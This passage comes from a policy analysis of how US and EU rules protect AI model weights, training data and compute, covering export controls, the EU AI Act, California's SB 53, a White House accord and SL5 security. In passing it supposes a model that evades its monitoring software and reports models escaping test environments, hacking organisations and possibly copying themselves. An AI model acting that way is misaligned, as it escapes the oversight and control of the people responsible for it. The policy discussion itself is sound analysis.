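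Publicly listing a few vital companies would send investors a much stronger signal than designating an AI sector with hundreds of members. The government could avoid much of that effect by keeping the list secret, as CISA does with Systemically Important Entities, or by designating the service rather than the company and planning how it would continue under a new owner.

### What outsiders could no longer see

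Secrecy helps companies admit weaknesses, but it can also hide those weaknesses from the people at risk. In 2013 a fertiliser depot exploded in the town of West, Texas, and killed 15 people. The next year the state's attorney general let officials use a homeland security law to withhold records of where companies stored dangerous chemicals. In 2019 the body that fined an electric utility $10 million withheld the utility's name, though reporters identified it as Duke Energy. The next year regulators stopped publishing even redacted accounts of the violations behind such fines, so customers can no longer see which kinds of failure recur.

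Designation could extend this secrecy to AI safety problems. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can evade the software that monitors it, and voluntarily tells CISA. Sector status would make it easier for the report to qualify for protection under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. If it qualified, journalists couldn't obtain it, and a customer harmed by the model couldn't use it directly in a lawsuit without the company's consent. Outside researchers, who often find flaws that developers miss, might never learn about the problem.

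The ANCHOR-CI councils meet in private, but CyberScoop notes that their records are still subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The 2002 act would exempt any protected reports among them from disclosure.

Without some secrecy, companies might tell officials nothing. FDD (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry stopped sharing its findings with the government after the old councils closed. CISA can still use a protected report to issue a public warning, as long as the warning does not identify the company.

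The protection covers only what companies volunteer. Congress could therefore let companies discuss an unfixed flaw privately while requiring developers to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents. State laws already do some of this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If Congress created an AI sector, it could state that these duties still applied, so that a company could not keep a report from the public by sending it to CISA first.

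## Would other rules protect these assets better?

Sector status puts almost no security duties on a company, so a government that wants developers to guard their weights has to use other laws. The strongest such law in force in December 2026 is the EU's AI Act. The most direct American attempt, a control on exporting weights, never took practical effect.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights to the controlled list, in a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule dealt mostly with AI chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains how the part on weights worked:

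1. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt.
2. Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in one of 19 listed places, among them the United States, Britain, Japan and Taiwan.
3. Companies from those places could receive the weights without a licence, but only if the site that stored them met set standards for data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

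The storage condition was probably the closest the United States has come to a binding security standard for weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for unclassified cloud systems, among the requirements. But the condition applied only to weights sent abroad, so a developer could have kept its weights on a badly defended server in California without breaking any rule.

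The threshold was roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model. BIS also allowed the threshold to rise as open-weight models improved. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, since there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a comparable one.

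On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the whole rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These are mainly objections to limits on chip sales, and BIS did not separately object to controlling weights.

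A year later the Commerce Department briefly controlled two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the legal basis of the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. The department relied on a 2018 export law and a rule about foreign military intelligence. It went further than before by treating a model itself as controlled technology and use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had said in three opinions since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

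On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", so the critical infrastructure label helped some of the model's customers even though Anthropic itself had no such status. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

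The government can evidently act against a named model within hours, but the letter only cut off customers' access. The weights stayed where they were and were no harder to steal. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

BIS formally deleted the weights control in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The new rule restricts compute instead. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will rent significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of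 processing performance, or about 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used in 2025. The rule would somewhat hinder a thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of people, but a spy agency running a few copies to look for software flaws would need far fewer chips.

Export controls do less for weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls on such weights can work only at certain chokepoints. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but would include free-speech protections in any licensing system. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code can be protected speech, but weights, unlike source code,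 are not written for people to read.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act protects weights more directly than NIS2 does, and it applies to companies that only train and serve models. Its strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the old American threshold, is presumed to be in this category. *Article 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for such a model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory text, applies this to the model's whole lifecycle and mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

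"Adequate" is vague, so in July 2025 the Commission published the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts. Under the code, a developer secures a model in three steps:

1. It sets a "security goal", which names the attackers that its defences should stop. These must include outside criminals, insiders and any others it expects, given what the model can do.
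2. It puts suitable defences in place. For unreleased weights, these include a register of every stored copy, encryption, limits on what can leave through software interfaces, and background checks on people with access. The developer also checks its training data for signs of tampering.
3. It tests the defences, partly through outside reviewers.

Criminals and insiders correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale of attackers. The code does not expressly require anyone to stop attacks by the most capable governments, though a frontier developer could hardly claim that it did not expect such attacks.

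According to the copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Raschka estimates that open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, so a developer's duty to guard a particular model under the code may not last long. But the duty applies again with each new model, so a company that stays at the frontier is never free of it for long.

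Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories must report the theft of a model's weights to the Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt.

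Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order their recall. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have fined anyone yet, and companies describe their security to the AI Office in more detail than to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the code has made weights safer.

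The Act isn't designed to keep a service running, and it does nothing for Common Crawl or Wikipedia. It may also fail to cover a model that a developer uses only internally and never puts on the European market, which is the kind The Cipher Brief described as most dangerous to lose.

### California's SB 53 and a possible federal override

California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

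SB 53 requires companies to follow the plans they publish but lets them decide what those plans contain, so a developer that published a modest plan and followed it would comply.

Its reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a two-terabyte model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule until somebody was hurt. By then it might be impossible to prove that the stolen model was involved.

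OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress copy the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a federal law and then override the state laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that the state laws would likely end before the federal replacement was working. Congress can easily cancel state laws, but the replacement would rely on tests and auditors that don't exist yet, so developers might be bound by neither state nor federal rules for some years. Khan also notes that OpenAI's annual audits would check a company against its own framework, the same weakness California's SB 53 already has.

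Opponents of the state laws have also tried to block them through Congress and the courts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the state laws.

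### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which host many other companies' models, did not sign.

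The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force announced some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor, and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

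None of these commitments mentions weights, so a company could reasonably include protection against theft among its technical controls or address only its models' behavior. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited audits and would gain from strict rules about who may do them, but the dated commitments set no qualifications for auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics have already complained about Anthropic and OpenAI relying on a few small research organisations for outside testing instead of established security firms.

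Companies could feel some pressure to comply even without a penalty, because Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, took part in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic before the company was blacklisted. But the accord had produced little more than a timetable by early December, and the first real evidence of whether companies will comply will come when they publish their standards or decline to.

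### Working towards SL5

None of these rules requires a developer to withstand the most capable governments. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5, the security level meant to stop such attackers, would take years and need help from the national security agencies, because companies cannot vet staff, detect foreign spies or inspect chips as well as a government can.

Washington has promised some of this help. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering. The Pentagon could demand far more through its contracts than CISA can, but only from companies that want to sell to it.

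The industry task force that Thiergart helps lead is working on the problem from the companies' side. No developer has publicly shown that it has reached SL5.

In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre published voluntary guidance on a more immediate problem, securing the closed environments in which developers test models. Johnson reports that over the preceding summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies advise companies to monitor tests from outside the environment, not to rely on AI systems alone to watch other AI systems, and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart. The guidance is also relevant to protecting weights, since a model that can break out of a test might be able to copy itself.

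A developer could keep serving customers under such tight security by storing only its unreleased weights at an isolated site and moving them to ordinary servers when it launches each model. That would protect a model in the months before launch, when a thief would gain most from it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The export rule and California's law both use 10^26 training operations as a sign that a model is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this sign is becoming unreliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

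Counting the operations is also hard. A developer might restart a failed training run from a saved copy, or use one model to generate training data for another. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts, and companies would have a reason to stay just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, instead of regulating each model by the computing used to train it. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies rather than product by product, because their products change faster than regulators can list them. Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and four with 5 × 10^25, and one of the smaller models turns out to be the best at hacking. A 10^26 threshold would protect only the largest model's weights and miss the most dangerous model.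 A rule for the company would protect all five, including any it never releases.

Spending is an imperfect sign as well. A company that distilled a rival's model could produce something powerful on a small budget, and the rule wouldn't cover it. Choosing whom to regulate also leaves open what they must do and which agency would enforce it. SB 53 already combines the two approaches, using operations to identify frontier models and revenue to identify large developers.

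### How the instruments compare

Scores are rough judgements from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The rescinded weights rule, SL5 and company regulation are scored as if each worked as designed, except on binding force, where the scores reflect the law in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US designation | 1: threat warnings and advice | 1: CISA can advise on tampering but not order checks | 2: suits outages best, if CISA has the staff | 1: incident reports once CISA's rule takes effect |
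| Export control on weights (2025) | 2: limits on transfers and storage abroad, but thieves need no licence | 1: secure storage also hinders tampering | 0: no duty to keep models running | 0: never enforced, now deleted |
| EU AI Act and code | 2: detailed defences, but developers name the attackers | 2: includes checks for tampered data | 1: protects infrastructure from attack, not service from outages | 3: large fines since August 2026 |
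| California's SB 53 | 1: companies choose their own defences | 1: frameworks cover changes to weights | 0: no duty on outages | 2: up to $1 million a violation |
| White House accord | 1: controls might include security | 1: auditors might check for tampering | 0: no commitment on outages | 0: voluntary |
| SL5 work | 3: aims to stop the strongest governments | 2: guards finished weights better than data from the web | 0: isolation makes it harder to serve customers | 0: no law requires it |
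| Regulation by company | 2: could cover weights, secrets and insiders | 2: could cover sabotage by staff | 1: possible, but not the aim | 0: no federal law yet |

The same instruments differ in which assets they reach.

| Instrument | Weights | Corpora | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US designation | 1: only through a developer that takes part | 1: only data that members hold | 2: existing sectors include data centres |
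| Export control on weights (2025) | 2: closed models above 10^26 operations | 0: only the separate bulk data rule limits some sales | 2: other export rules restrict who gets chips, but don't protect sites |
| EU AI Act and code | 3: names them directly, while they lead open models | 1: checks for tampering, but no help for public sources | 2: covers the model's physical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | 2: unreleased weights of large developers | 0: no duty to secure data | 0: no duty to secure data centres |
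| White House accord | 1: only if companies choose to include them | 0: no commitment on data | 0: no commitment on data centres |
| SL5 work | 3: designed mainly for them | 1: protects copies kept on the secure site | 2: hardens the sites that hold weights |
| Regulation by company | 3: every model a company trains | 1: could cover data held in-house | 1: could cover a developer's own sites, but perhaps not rented ones |
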